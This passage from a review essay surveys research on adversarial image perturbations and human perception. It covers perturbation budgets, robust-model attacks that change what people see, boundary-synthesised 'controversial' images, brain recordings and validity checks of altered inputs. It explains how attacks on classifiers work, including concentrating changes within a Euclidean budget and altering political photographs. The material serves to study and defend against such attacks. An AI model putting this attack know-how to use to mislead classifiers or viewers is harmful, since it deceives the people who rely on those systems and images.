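The bias is the share of trials on which people chose the version that the networks scored as more like the target class, minus 50%. A bias of 6 points means that people's choices matched the networks' scores on 56% of trials. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals for the average, so they do not show how much individuals differ. The bias grew with the budget and was larger for some target classes than for others. It was detectable even at 2/255, a change that people in Laidlaw's same-or-different test barely noticed.

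The cat-or-truck test is the most convincing of the three. Participants judged the same pair of images on both questions, "which looks more cat-like?" and "which looks more truck-like?". Someone who always picks the more distorted version, or the sharper one, will agree with the networks on one question and disagree on the other, scoring 50% overall. Only a person who responds to the question can score higher. In the test with mirrored perturbations, the unmirrored versions looked more distorted, though a control experiment suggested that people were not choosing on that basis.

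Participants could still have reached these answers by reasoning. They knew that the researchers would compare their choices with a machine's. At 16/255, a person might notice fur-like streaks and conclude that the image must be the "cat" version, much as Zhou and Firestone's participants made educated guesses about fooling images. Veerabadran's group found no sign that more conspicuous perturbations had more influence, which counts against this explanation. However, they measured conspicuousness with a structural similarity index, and such formulas are poor predictors of how people judge single pictures. At 2/255, there is so little to see that deliberate reasoning seems unlikely.

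In either case, the picture still shows an omelette. Even at a perturbation size of 16/255, participants made few mistakes when they had to name what a single altered picture showed.

### Why a reliable effect can be so small

At 2/255, participants in the cat-or-truck test went with the perturbation on 52% of trials. If the four budgets had equal numbers of trials, each of the 389 people gave 24 answers at this budget, for a total of 9,336. The standard error of a share near 50% is then

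√(0.5 × 0.5 / 9,336) = 0.0052, or about half a percentage point

A result 2 percentage points above 50% is nearly four standard errors above what guessing would produce, so it would very rarely happen by chance. The paper's test statistic of 3.45 is fairly close to this rough estimate.

But one participant's answers are too few to show a bias of 2 points, because someone who guesses on 24 trials will typically score about 10 points above or below 50%. Veerabadran and colleagues report an effect size of 0.18, meaning that the average bias was 0.18 times the standard deviation between participants. The standard deviation was therefore about 11 points, so guessing could explain nearly all the differences between people at this budget.

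The perturbations affected the networks far more strongly than they affected people. A network that was not used to make the perturbations chose the answer they favored on 85.3% of the same kind of choices. That rate is equivalent to following the perturbation on 71% of trials and guessing on the rest, compared with 4% for people. If every picture shifted every person's choices by the same 2 points, a majority vote would need about 670 people to match this network.

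The effect on people also varies between pictures, and a picture's effect on another network only weakly predicts its effect on people. The rank correlation between the two was 0.13 when one version was more cat-like and the other less so, 0.29 with mirrored perturbations, and 0.18 in the cat-or-truck test.

Veerabadran and colleagues attribute a small part of the gap to inattention, since a participant who stops looking falls to chance, or 50%. They think deeper differences between people and models matter more. People learn from much richer experience than labelled photographs, use vision for many purposes besides classification, and see a scene as separate objects in three dimensions.

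The researchers also compared convolutional networks, which build up a picture from small neighbouring regions, with self-attention networks, which can relate distant regions directly. In a version of the cat-or-truck test, perturbations from convolutional networks produced a bias of 1.5 points and those from self-attention networks 2.5 points, a difference that could be due to chance. But when 396 people saw one version from each design, both perturbed towards the same class, they chose the self-attention version 10 to 13 points more often than chance.

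Veerabadran's group suggest that self-attention networks rely more on shape, as people do, and they found that these networks' perturbations follow the edges of objects more closely. That may explain the large preference, but so could a general liking for the version with clearer lines, whatever class the perturbations aimed at. Both versions aimed at the same class, so the researchers could not rule this out by reversing the question, as they did with "cat" and "truck".

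Elsayed and colleagues warn that someone could alter a politician's photograph to make the person seem unusually trustworthy or untrustworthy. Veerabadran and colleagues think an attack might make a politician look more cat-like or dog-like, but leave open whether perturbations can shift impressions such as trust. They add that an effect too weak to matter for any one viewer could still be reliable across a large population.

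### Perturbations from robust models

In theory, perturbations from a robust model should change features that people can see. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested this on 119 people. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, with no scrambled pattern after it. Participants then chose among nine buttons: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect.

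The perturbations came from four versions of ResNet50, one with standard training and three with adversarial training at Euclidean budgets of 1, 3 and 10. The researchers also mixed in plain circles and triangles to measure how often each person pressed the wrong button by accident, and corrected the results for these slips.

Perturbations from the standard network barely changed what people reported, even at a budget of 30. Perturbations of the same size from the network trained at a budget of 3 led people to report something other than the original animal about 90% of the time. When the perturbations targeted a particular class, people named that class about 60% of the time.

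Comparing the results with the 11% expected from random guessing among nine buttons understates the effect. A person who clearly sees a dog will almost never press "crab", so if a perturbation did nothing, reports of the target class should be close to zero. The researchers also blended each photograph with a random picture of the target class, up to the same perturbation budget, and this did not raise reports of that class.

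The effect persists when people have longer to look. Gaziv and colleagues varied the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds and saw little change in how often people named something other than the original animal. The effect also occurs with other starting pictures. People named the target class 51% of the time when the starting pictures showed the same kinds of animal but came from a different source, and 55% of the time when they were arbitrary pictures from the internet and social media. The figure was 70% when the starting picture was random noise, although for some target classes the resulting images often did not look convincing.

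The network adversarially trained at a budget of 3 was the most effective of the three. The one trained at 1 was much less effective, and the one trained at 10 needed somewhat larger changes to get the same effect. This fits the earlier finding, from an automatic measure, that gradients match the structure of natural images best at intermediate robustness. Three training levels are too few to locate the best budget.

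The standard network's failure is compatible with Veerabadran's results, which also came from standard networks, if such networks' perturbations have a real but very weak influence on people. Veerabadran's group combined six networks, which should cancel some of the patterns peculiar to each, and asked people for a comparison in which the original object gave no help. A 2-point effect in such a comparison could easily disappear when people name a picture in which the original object is still plainly visible.

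*L-WISE* (2024) found that a robust model can also be used to make pictures easier for people to recognise, by altering them to raise the model's score for their true class. That score also predicted how often people would get an unaltered picture wrong.

### Subtly altered or visibly redrawn

A Euclidean budget of 30 is hard to picture. Gaziv's photographs have 150,528 values between 0 and 1, so the root-mean-square change per value is

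30 / √150,528 = 30 / 388 = 0.077, or about 20/255

This puts the budget on roughly the same scale as the others. The root-mean-square change cannot exceed the largest change to any single value, so the limits used by the other two teams also cap their root-mean-square changes.

| Experiment | Source of the perturbations | Root-mean-square change, out of 255 | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | ten standard networks | at most 32 | 4 to 9 points more errors in a brief glimpse |
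| Veerabadran and colleagues, cat or truck | six standard networks | at most 2 to 16 | average bias of 5 to 7 points |
| Gaziv and colleagues | one standard network | at most 20 | almost none |
| Gaziv and colleagues | one robust network | at most 20 | about 90% of reports leave the original class |

The last two rows use the same starting photographs, task and budget, so the size of the change cannot explain the difference between them. The difference depends on where in the picture the change goes and what it depicts.

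Any Euclidean limit also lets an attacker concentrate the change in one place. A limit of 30 allows 4,800 pixels, nearly a tenth of the picture, to change by a quarter of the full brightness range. An attacker could use that to draw a new muzzle or a pair of eyes over an animal's head, which Veerabadran's limit of 16/255 on every value would not allow.

Gaziv and colleagues call changes up to 30 "low-norm" because random noise of that size leaves people's recognition intact and two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. Neither fact shows that a change of that size is subtle. Random noise is spread over directions that mostly don't matter to people's recognition, and it mostly fails to change a network's output too. Much of the distance between two photographs comes from background, lighting and position, which an attacker can leave alone while turning one animal into another.

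The experiment did not include a detection test, so nobody knows how many participants would have called these pictures altered. In other studies, people often spotted changes of 8/255 or 16/255, which suggests that many viewers would notice a change of 20/255, especially if it is concentrated in a few places.

Elsayed's group assumed that a perturbation fools people only if a viewer with unlimited time would still see the original class. By that standard, many of Gaziv's pictures may not be adversarial. If most viewers call an altered dog a crab, and a longer look makes little difference, then small changes may have turned the picture into one of a crab, in which case a network that labels it "crab" is right.

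The results are still evidence that having time to look does not make people safe from adversarial changes. Attacks on standard networks failed with unhurried viewers, but changes of similar size found with a robust network worked. This is closer to Elsayed's second explanation, that the earlier attacks missed the changes that affect people. However, viewers had only eight-tenths of a second to look, and Gaziv and colleagues do not claim that a change this small exists for every photograph and every class.

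### Recordings from human and monkey brains

A small brain-imaging study fits the evidence that adversarial images made with standard networks influence people only weakly. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2018), in *Dissociable neural representations of adversarially perturbed images in convolutional neural networks*, scanned three people, one of them an author, while they looked at three sets of 40 pictures: ordinary photographs, the same photographs with small perturbations that made AlexNet misclassify them, and noise-like fooling images that AlexNet put in the same classes as the photographs.

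For each visual area, the researchers measured how much the brain's response differed between every two pictures in a set. They then checked whether the same pairs were similar or different across sets. In nearly every area, the perturbed photographs kept the pattern of the originals, while the fooling images mostly did not. So the brain's responses matched what people see rather than AlexNet's classifications. But this method compares overall patterns, so it could easily miss an effect as weak as the one in Veerabadran's tests.

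Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, recorded from face-selective neurons in two macaques and showed the same pictures to people. In the hardest task, they tried to make human faces pass for monkey faces, and people saw each face for at least a second. Perturbations from a group of 14 ordinary networks were essentially ineffective on both neurons and people, even at a root-mean-square change of 28/255.

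The researchers then fitted a standard network to the responses of 22 neurons in one monkey, and searched for changes to human faces that would make the simulated neurons respond as they do to monkey faces. With changes of the same size, people took 64% of the altered faces for monkey faces, while a classifier using the real neurons' activity labeled only 19% as monkey faces. The search method and the penalty on fine-grained noise were the same as for the ordinary networks, so the difference from those networks' results probably comes from the goal of the search. Adversarial training may not be the only way to find changes that shift people's judgments.

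When the task was to make monkey faces or noise look like human faces, blending the picture with a human face worked best, and this needs no guidance from a network. Yuan's group also report that networks change their answer at a threshold more than 100 times lower than people do, measured in squared change. For human faces turned into monkey faces, half of the attacks succeeded at a root-mean-square change of about 1.4/255 on networks and 27/255 on people, a ratio of about 19.

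Individual neurons seem more sensitive than people's answers suggest. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological*, attacked neurons in the primate visual system and found them about as susceptible as robustly trained networks. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, used this sensitivity to control chosen neurons in macaques. They recorded responses at about ten sites in a late visual area, fitted a network to those responses overnight, and showed the monkeys altered photographs the next day.

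The researchers could barely see the alterations, but the altered pictures typically moved brain activity in the intended direction by 2.7 times its normal spread, which was less than the network had predicted. A large change in ten places in the brain doesn't necessarily change what an animal recognises, and the monkeys only had to look at the pictures, so the experiment doesn't show whether they saw anything different.

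*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) compared models of human brain-scan responses. Perturbations from models built on standard networks looked like noise. When perturbations from models built on robust networks targeted a face-selective area, they made pictures look either more or less face-like. The evidence so far comes only from models, but the researchers planned to use these pictures in later experiments on people.

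### A shared push without a shared boundary

If a perturbation pushes both a network and a person towards "dog", both respond to some of the same evidence for dogs, but they may still draw the line between cats and dogs in very different places.

Suppose e measures how dog-like an animal's ears are and t measures a faint dog-like texture, with 0 halfway between cat and dog for both. A person calls the animal a dog if e is above 0. A standard network relies mainly on texture and classifies the animal as a dog if e + 10t is above 0. The most efficient attack on the network raises t by 0.5 and e by 0.05, which raises the network's score by 5.05 and the person's by 0.05. The person's judgment shifts in the same direction as the network's, but so slightly that the shift shows only when the person is nearly undecided or has to compare two versions of the same picture.

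For a picture with clearly cat-like ears (e = −1) and a faint dog-like texture (t = 0.5), the network's score is +4, so it answers "dog", while the person sees a cat. The shared push doesn't reveal this disagreement, because it shows only that the ears count in the same direction for both.

A robust network has a boundary closer to the person's, say e + 0.3t = 0. An attack on it has to change mostly the ears, so a large enough change will also cross the person's boundary. This could explain why Gaziv's perturbations were so effective. But a picture with e = −0.2 and t = 1 still scores +0.1, so the network classifies it as a dog while the person sees a cat. Reznik and colleagues likewise point out that partial correspondence is enough for perturbations to transfer in the real experiments. When they pitted robust models against each other, each model agreed with people only about half the time.

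Data from Gaziv and colleagues already show signs of such a gap. People typically needed a perturbation about twice as large to abandon the original class as often as a separately trained robust network did. At a perturbation budget of 30, most pictures are past both boundaries, so neither people nor the network classify them as the original animal. With smaller changes, the network's answer has often switched while people still see the original animal, and they cannot tell from the picture that the answer has switched.

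## Images made on the boundary between two classes

An adversarial attack alters a clear photograph until a network assigns it to a different class, which reveals little about where people would place the boundary between the classes. A more direct test uses images synthesised so that one classifier gives two classes about equal probability, or so that two classifiers give different labels. If people place the boundary where a classifier does, they should disagree about how to label the images on that boundary.

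### Two loss functions

Wei and colleagues made both kinds of image with cross-entropy, a measure of how far a model's probabilities are from a set of target probabilities. It multiplies the logarithm of each of the model's probabilities by the matching target, adds the results and reverses the sign. For an image between 3 and 7, the target is one half for each digit:

loss = −½ log p(3) − ½ log p(7)

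The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the model gives each of the two chosen digits a probability of 50%. It rises to 1.20 if the model gives 90% to the 3 and 10% to the other chosen digit, and to 2.30 if both get 10% and the rest goes to other digits. Minimising the loss therefore balances the probabilities of the two chosen digits and keeps those of other digits low. In software testing, *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (2024) uses inputs with similarly balanced predictions to probe a system.

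For a controversial stimulus, model 1 should answer 3 and model 2 should answer 7:

loss = −log p₁(3) − log p₂(7)

This is 0.10 when each model gives its assigned digit a probability of 95%, and more than 3 when both models give 95% to a 3. The resulting image lies on different sides of the two models' boundaries, and it can be far from both because each model classifies it with high confidence.

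Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, introduced this method with a slightly different score:

score = min{p_A(3), 1 − p_A(7), p_B(7), 1 − p_B(3)}

The models rated each digit separately, so a model could detect both digits or neither. Taking the minimum means an image scores well only if model A detects a 3 and no 7, and model B detects a 7 and no 3. The target score was at least 0.75. If two models had exactly the same boundaries, no such image would exist.

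Researchers can use this method without knowing the right answer in advance. When two models confidently assign different classes to an image, at least one must be wrong, and people's answers can show which. An ordinary attack relies on the assumption that a small change leaves the true class intact, which is doubtful for the perturbations from robust models that sway people's judgments.

### What an image generator adds

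Golan and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted the pixels directly. When they adjusted an image so that two standard networks classified it differently, it usually looked like noise or meaningless texture to people, even if one of the networks had also been trained on images without digits. Such an image counts against both networks. But, as Reznik and colleagues point out, classifiers learn to tell classes apart, and an image that shows nothing recognizable does not directly test where they separate one class from another.

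To keep the images readable, Wei's group used a diffusion model trained on handwritten digits, which turns noise into a digit over many small steps. After each step they also moved the image a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

next image = denoised image − γ · (gradient of the loss)

The diffusion model makes the image look more like a digit, while guidance from the classifier moves it towards the boundary. The number γ sets the strength of this guidance.

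Reznik and colleagues left their generator, BigGAN, unchanged and searched for inputs to it. Each input had 130 numbers, of which 128 were random noise and two set the mixture of the two target classes. An evolutionary search tried 22 candidates at a time for up to 500 rounds, shifting towards those with the lowest loss. The search needed only the classifiers' probabilities, and it adjusted 130 numbers instead of 150,528 pixel values.

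The generator also makes the results harder to interpret, because it can produce images that are ambiguous to people even without a classifier guiding it. People will disagree about a blend of a 4 and a 9, for example, however a network classifies it. Wei's group also filtered the images for readability. They asked people whether thousands of generated images were digits, trained a small network on the answers of 276 participants, and kept only images that this network rated above 0.5.

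### Digits that leave a network undecided

Wei and colleagues used five classifiers, from logistic regression to a vision transformer, with accuracies between 92.7% and 98.9% on ordinary digits. They generated 10,000 images for which one classifier was split between two digits, giving each a probability above 40%, and another 10,000 for which two classifiers chose different digits, each with more than 90% confidence.

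Participants saw one image at a time, with no time limit, and chose a digit from 0 to 9. Of the 400 people recruited, 154 did poorly on check images and were excluded. The remaining 246 gave 116,715 answers on 19,943 images, a dataset that the researchers call variMNIST. They sorted the images by how people's answers fell on the two target digits:

| Outcome | Share of answers on the two targets together | Share on the less popular target |
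|---|---|---|
| success | at least 80% | at least 10% |
| bias | at least 80% | under 10% |
| failure | under 80% | any |

Nearly 80% of the images were classed as success or bias, which Wei's group take as evidence that their method guides people's answers. This shows that people usually saw one of the two intended digits, but only the success images divided people between them. On bias images, people mostly agreed on one digit while the network was undecided or two networks disagreed, which is evidence against people and networks sharing a boundary.

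The success label is noisy because each image received only about six answers. If five people answer 3 and one answers 7, the image counts as a success, though the single 7 could be a slip. If 15% of all people would see a 7 and the rest a 3, six people will all answer 3 about 38% of the time, and the image will count as bias. Wei and colleagues report that people's answers varied on more than half of the images, but with six answers this can mean that only one person disagreed.

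The success rate depended heavily on the pair of digits. It was above 35% for 1 and 7, 1 and 2, and 4 and 9, but below 3% for 1 and 8, 2 and 9, and 7 and 8. People may find few shapes that could pass for either a 7 or an 8, even though a classifier has a boundary between any two digits.

People disagreed with each other more often about images made to get different labels from two classifiers than about images made to lie on one classifier's decision boundary. They chose the digit assigned to either convolutional network, VGG or CORnet, nearly 60% of the time, compared with about 30% for the vision transformer and 20% for logistic regression.

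### When the network learns from people's answers

A stricter test of a shared boundary is whether people disagree most about the images on which a network is most uncertain. Wei and colleagues measured both disagreement and uncertainty with entropy, which is zero when all of people's answers, or all of the network's probability, fall on one digit, and grows as they spread across more digits. For VGG, the rank correlation between the two was only 0.08, so the network's uncertainty was almost no help in predicting which images people would disagree about.

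The way the images were chosen may have lowered this figure. Of the 20,000 images, 2,000 were selected because VGG was uncertain about them, and another 4,000 because VGG was confident but another network disagreed. The selection therefore fixed VGG's entropy at high or low values for 30% of the set, regardless of what people saw. A network whose uncertainty was more human-like would presumably still have scored higher than 0.08, but the same network might do better on images not selected this way.

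The researchers then trained VGG further on a mixture of ordinary digits and people's answers to the boundary images, which raised the correlation on validation images to 0.74. The images therefore contain enough information to predict which ones will divide people. But the training moved the network's boundary to fit people's answers, so the higher correlation is not evidence that people could see the original boundary.

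People also draw the boundary in different places. A separate copy of the network trained on each person's answers predicted that person's answers about 5 percentage points more accurately than the group version did, and accuracy improved for 241 of the 246 participants.

Wei's group used this to try to make pairs of people disagree. Eighteen new participants each judged about 500 digits, and the researchers trained a model of each person on that person's answers. For each pair, they then generated about 180 images on which the two models disagreed. The share of images on which the two people chose different target digits was only about 3 percentage points higher than for the original images. When they did differ, they differed in the predicted direction about 12 points more often. A few hundred answers therefore reveal only a little about where one person's boundary lies.

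### Facial expressions

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability*, applied the approach to faces near a network's boundary between two of six emotions, such as fear and surprise. They showed each face for 200 milliseconds and asked participants to choose one of the six. After exclusions, 66 people gave 22,450 answers on 1,678 images, or about 13 per image.

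The images were less tightly constrained to lie near a boundary than the digits were. As printed, the loss multiplies each predicted probability by its target, so it falls as the total probability of the two emotions rises and is equally low for a 50–50 split and for complete certainty in one. The balance between the emotions had to come from a later filter, which kept images on which both emotions scored higher than they do on three quarters of the real photographs in a standard collection. That threshold may not be very high for an emotion that few photographs show.

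Success and bias again made up nearly 80% of the images, but the matching total is a coincidence, because the definitions were different. Here the two target emotions together needed only 60% of the answers, and a success required more than 25% for each. For DAN, a network built for recognising expressions, the correlation between its entropy and people's rose from 0.26 to 0.85 after it was trained on people's answers.

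Deng and colleagues conclude that images that confuse networks also make people more uncertain. This conclusion requires a comparison with ordinary faces shown equally briefly, because people often disagree about those too. However, apart from ten check trials per person, participants saw only the generated images.

### How often people disagree about ordinary images

Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, studied two existing collections of images that had not been selected for being near a boundary. FER+ contains small greyscale photographs of faces, each with up to ten people's judgments of the expression. CIFAR-10H contains the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs, each labelled by about 50 people. Singh and Pakrashi trained eight networks for each collection and compared the networks' answers with people's.

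On FER+, the eight networks disagreed among themselves about 1,562 of the 3,572 test faces. People disagreed about 88% of those faces, 59% of the faces on which all the networks agreed, and 72% of the faces overall. Disagreement among networks predicts disagreement among people, but a researcher who tested only the 1,562 faces would greatly overestimate how well, because the 88% looks like strong evidence for shared boundaries without the other figures.

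Only 54% of the faces that divided people also divided the networks, so the overlap is weaker in this direction. Singh and Pakrashi stress these silent cases, in which people disagree but all eight networks agree. They make up 33.5% of FER+ and 50.4% of CIFAR-10H.

People were unanimous less often than networks on CIFAR-10H partly because there were more of them. If every person and network independently departed from the majority answer 2% of the time, 51 people would be unanimous on about 36% of the photographs and eight networks on about 85%. The actual figures were 35.7% and 83.5%. FER+ is a better comparison because the numbers of people and networks are similar, and there the networks were still unanimous twice as often as people.

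Correlations avoid this problem. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) reports them for tasks in which a reader decides whether a statement follows from a text or from a picture. Together with the other studies, they suggest that a model's own uncertainty is usually a weak guide to people's:

| Images or texts | Rank correlation between model and human uncertainty |
|---|---|
| boundary digits, VGG, Wei and colleagues | 0.08, then 0.74 after training on people's answers |
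| boundary faces, DAN, Deng and colleagues | 0.26, then 0.85 after training on people's answers |
| ordinary photographs, eight networks, Singh and Pakrashi | 0.24 to 0.55 |
| statements about texts, *In the Eye of the Beholder* | median 0.235 |
| statements about pictures, *In the Eye of the Beholder* | median 0.147 |

### Whose side people take when two models disagree

Golan and colleagues showed 30 people 720 controversial stimuli and 100 ordinary digits, and asked them to rate how likely each of the ten digits was to be present in each image. Participants could reject both models' answers by giving every digit a zero. Kriegeskorte also notes in the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* that two opposed models can both be wrong.

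A generative classifier, which learns what images of each digit look like and picks the digit that best accounts for a new image, predicted people's ratings best. When Golan's group made images that this model and a standard network classified as different digits, the result was almost always readable as the digit the generative model chose. On ordinary digits alone, however, the standard networks predicted people's ratings better.

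In a second experiment, on small photographs, 60 people rated images made from seven models. A network trained both to classify images and to model what they look like predicted the ratings best overall, followed by two robust networks. On the controversial stimuli alone, it did not differ significantly from the robust networks. In both experiments, the other participants' ratings predicted a participant's ratings better than any model did.

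Since robust networks did better than standard ones, Reznik and colleagues then tested robust networks against each other. They used a ResNet-101, a ConvNeXt-L and two transformers, ViT-B and Swin-L. For each of the six possible pairs of models, they took every ordered pair from eight classes, such as "lion" and "garbage truck", and ran the search eight times. For each class pair, they kept the three images on which the models disagreed most confidently, which gave 6 × 56 × 3 = 1,008 images. Sixty people each judged 168 images, so every image received ten answers.

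Participants had to choose between the two models' labels, so each answer matched exactly one model. Because each of the four models was used for the same number of images, their average agreement with people had to be 50%. Agreement was 51.3% for ResNet-101, 50.8% for ConvNeXt-L, 49.3% for Swin-L and 48.6% for ViT-B.

The design did allow individual models to score above or below 50%, however. Reznik's group simulated participants whose answers followed one model's outputs, with as much variation as real people show. The simulated participants agreed with that model on 85% to 88% of its images. Because the four scores must average 50%, the other three models would have had to average about 38%. In the real data, no model scored clearly higher than the others, and people did not reliably favour either model in any of the six pairs.

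Inconsistent answers from participants do not explain this, because the majority choice of the other nine people predicted a participant's answer 85% to 87% of the time. Even on images where all ten people agreed, the models agreed with them 45% to 55% of the time. In a comparison that included degrees of confidence, the two convolutional models showed a weak positive match with people, and the transformers showed no statistically reliable match.

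A score of 50% does not measure how far a model's boundaries are from people's. Four models that each agreed with people on 99% of all images could produce the same result if the search found its images among the remaining 1% and the models made mistakes equally often. The result shows that none of the four is much closer to people than the others on these images, and that the search can find confident mistakes.

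Comparing people with models that were not used to make the images is less circular. Reznik and colleagues tested 17 other robust classifiers on all 1,008 images. On average, these models matched a participant's answer 67.3% of the time, and the best model did so 73.2% of the time. Two participants matched each other 81.3% of the time. After correcting for guessing between two labels, the average agreement is about 35% between models and participants and 63% between participants. More robust models did not agree with people reliably more often than less robust ones.

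The 14-percentage-point gap is the study's best evidence that robust models as a group place class boundaries differently from people, but it comes from selected images. The 17 models were trained on the same photograph collection as the four targeted models, and several share their general design, so they may make some of the same mistakes that the search found. Reznik's group had excluded the most closely related models, such as those built directly on a targeted one. On ordinary photographs of lions and garbage trucks, people and models would presumably agree almost every time.

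### A path that no classifier chose

Psychologists have long located people's category boundaries by gradually changing one thing into another. *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup* (2022) lists such studies on vowels, faces and three-dimensional shapes. The experimenter decides in advance how one thing changes into the other, so the images do not depend on the mistakes of any classifier under test.

Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, made 300 images that blend ducks and rabbits. A text-to-image generator represents "a duck" and "a rabbit" as two lists of numbers, and the researchers mixed these lists in five proportions, from 30% to 70% rabbit. Nineteen people saw each image for half a second and answered "duck" or "rabbit". Eight ImageNet classifiers, none of which was used to make the images, classified the same set.

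The analysis fits an S-shaped curve to the answers. In its simplest form, the chance of answering "rabbit" at a mixture α is

P(rabbit) = 1 / (1 + exp[−β(α − α₀)])

α₀ is the boundary, where both answers are equally likely, and β sets how sharply the answers change around it. At a middle setting for how closely the generator follows the text, people's boundary was at 48% rabbit, while the classifiers' were between 40% and 46%. At 47% rabbit, all eight classifiers would therefore lean towards "rabbit" and people towards "duck". The classifiers' boundaries were further from the midpoint than people's at every setting, and a second experiment with elephants and rabbits showed a similar but smaller difference.

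Part of the shift may come from the labels. ImageNet has no general class for ducks, so the researchers used "drake" and "red-breasted merganser", which may fit a generic duck worse than the three rabbit and hare classes fit a generic rabbit. Hu and colleagues also report that most classifiers switched more sharply than people did. That finding is less certain because many of the estimated slopes lie outside their own confidence intervals.

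The apparent agreement depends heavily on which images are chosen. ResNet-50's boundary was at 42% rabbit, so it and most people would give different answers only between 42% and 48%. If each has a single boundary along the path, they would agree on about 94% of images spaced evenly from pure duck to pure rabbit. A search for disagreement would return only images between 42% and 48%, and agreement on those would be zero. This is only one path, though, and it follows a change that the generator learned from captioned pictures. In directions that no caption describes, the two boundaries may be much further apart, and finding those places requires a search like Reznik's.

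## Checks of whether altered inputs keep their meaning for people

When a model changes its answer on an altered picture of a horse, researchers usually count the new answer as an error. This is correct only if people still see a horse. If they now see a deer, "deer" is the right answer, and a model that still answers "horse" is wrong. An altered input is valid if people still give it the label it is supposed to have.

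To test validity, researchers show people the altered inputs, ask what they see, and count how often the answer matches the original label. They also need answers for unaltered inputs, because people misread some of those too. Validity is different from visibility, since someone can notice that a digit is covered in white specks and still read it easily.

### Digits and photographs

In 2015, Papernot and colleagues ran an early check of whether people could still read handwritten digits altered by an adversarial attack. They asked 349 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk whether each image was a digit and, if so, which one. Participants identified 95.3% of the unaltered digits correctly. They identified about 90% correctly when the attack had changed up to 14.29% of the pixels (112 of 784), and 71% when it had changed more. Nearly all successful attacks changed less than 14.29% of the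 pixels.

If the attack caused all the extra misreadings below the threshold, people no longer saw the original digit in about one of every 18 altered images. That makes little difference to the attack's 97% success rate. The paper also concludes that people cannot perceive the perturbation, but the experiment does not show this. Nobody asked participants whether the digits looked altered, and the main version of the attack turns pixels fully white on a black background. Reading the digit correctly also does not help people much in guessing the model's answer. Zhou and Firestone's participants matched it only 16% of the time on the same kind of digits.

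The original label can also be a poor standard even for unaltered pictures. In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, Stock and Cisse (2017) asked five people about each unaltered ImageNet photograph that a ResNet-101 had misclassified, to see whether they judged the network's answer relevant to it. Counting an answer as right when at least four of the five said yes lowered the network's error rate from 22.7% to 9.5%. Many of the photographs show several things, but ImageNet gives each only one label.

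They then attacked photographs from 20 classes and asked the same question. The error rate fell from 92.0% to 76.8%. In one example, the attack changed the network's answer from "jeep" to "ambulance" on a photograph of a jeep with a red cross. Someone who accepts "ambulance" for that photograph might also accept "jeep", so the result shows that the new answer is sometimes defensible, but not whether the old one still fits.

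The error rate fell further, to 70.7%, when people saw only the parts of each picture that an explanation method had marked as important for the network's answer. Stock and Cisse count this as a benefit of explanations. But hiding the rest of the picture also hides evidence that the answer is wrong, so people may have had less reason to object.

### Small photographs that fooled a robust model

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained what was then the most robust model for CIFAR-10. It correctly classified 93.7% of the 10,000 test photographs unaltered, and 73.7% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value. Under attack, it failed on the other 2,629 photographs, including about 630 that it presumably got wrong even without an attack.

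Three members of the research team and GPT-4, an AI model that accepts images, labelled the altered versions of these photographs and marked their confidence as high or low. Bartoldson's team called a photograph valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 photographs were valid and 727 were not.

The rule is fairly lenient. If all four raters guessed at random among the ten classes, at least two of them would be right on about 5% of the photographs. A photograph also counts as valid if one person confidently gives the original label while the other two confidently see something else. The three researchers also know what their study is about, so they are not typical viewers, and a larger group might recognise more or fewer of the photographs. The count of 727 is therefore a rough estimate.

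On average, the three people were right on about 64% of the 2,629 photographs, and GPT-4 on 44%. To estimate human accuracy on the whole test set, Bartoldson's team assumed that people would get all of the other 7,371 right:

(7,371 + 0.637 × 2,629) / 10,000 = 90.5%

Nobody tested that assumption, and if people misread 3% of the 7,371, the estimate would drop to about 88%. The researchers also note that the attack targeted their model, so the figure does not measure how well people would do against an attack aimed at them.

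For 39% of the invalid photographs (about 280), most human raters gave the same wrong label as the model. Bartoldson's team call these deceptive, because the attack seems to have drawn an object of another class. The rest are ambiguous and show no clear object. Both kinds fit Gaziv's finding, on larger photographs, that attacks on robust models can change what people see. An attack on a standard model rarely needs to change what people see, so a higher share of that model's failures should be on valid inputs. As models become more robust, invalid inputs probably account for a larger share of the remaining failures.

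Bartoldson's team also extrapolated from many smaller training runs and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited computing power and ideal training data. They treat the match between this prediction and their estimate for humans as support for both figures. The match may be partly luck, given how few people took part.

A model from 2024 still held the CIFAR-10 record for robust accuracy in July 2026. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists its robust accuracy as 75.28%, which is 1.6 percentage points above the score that Bartoldson's team reported, and its accuracy on unaltered photographs as 93.6%. The model uses the same type and size of network as Bartoldson's, with an added step from *MeanSparse* (2024) that blocks small variations of each internal feature around its average. If people no longer see the correct label in about 727 photographs after an attack,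 a model that classified every photograph as people do could reach only about 93% robust accuracy, apart from lucky guesses. That ceiling is also uncertain, because an attack on a different model would alter the photographs differently.

### Reviews with replaced words

An attack on a text classifier usually replaces a few words and is supposed to preserve the meaning. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) tested how 378 people perceived texts altered by nine such attacks. The texts were film and service reviews of up to 50 words, and the attacks had made a model mistake positive reviews for negative ones or the reverse. Each participant first read five altered and five original reviews, one at a time and in mixed order. They judged whether each review was positive or negative, how clear it was, and whether a computer had altered it.

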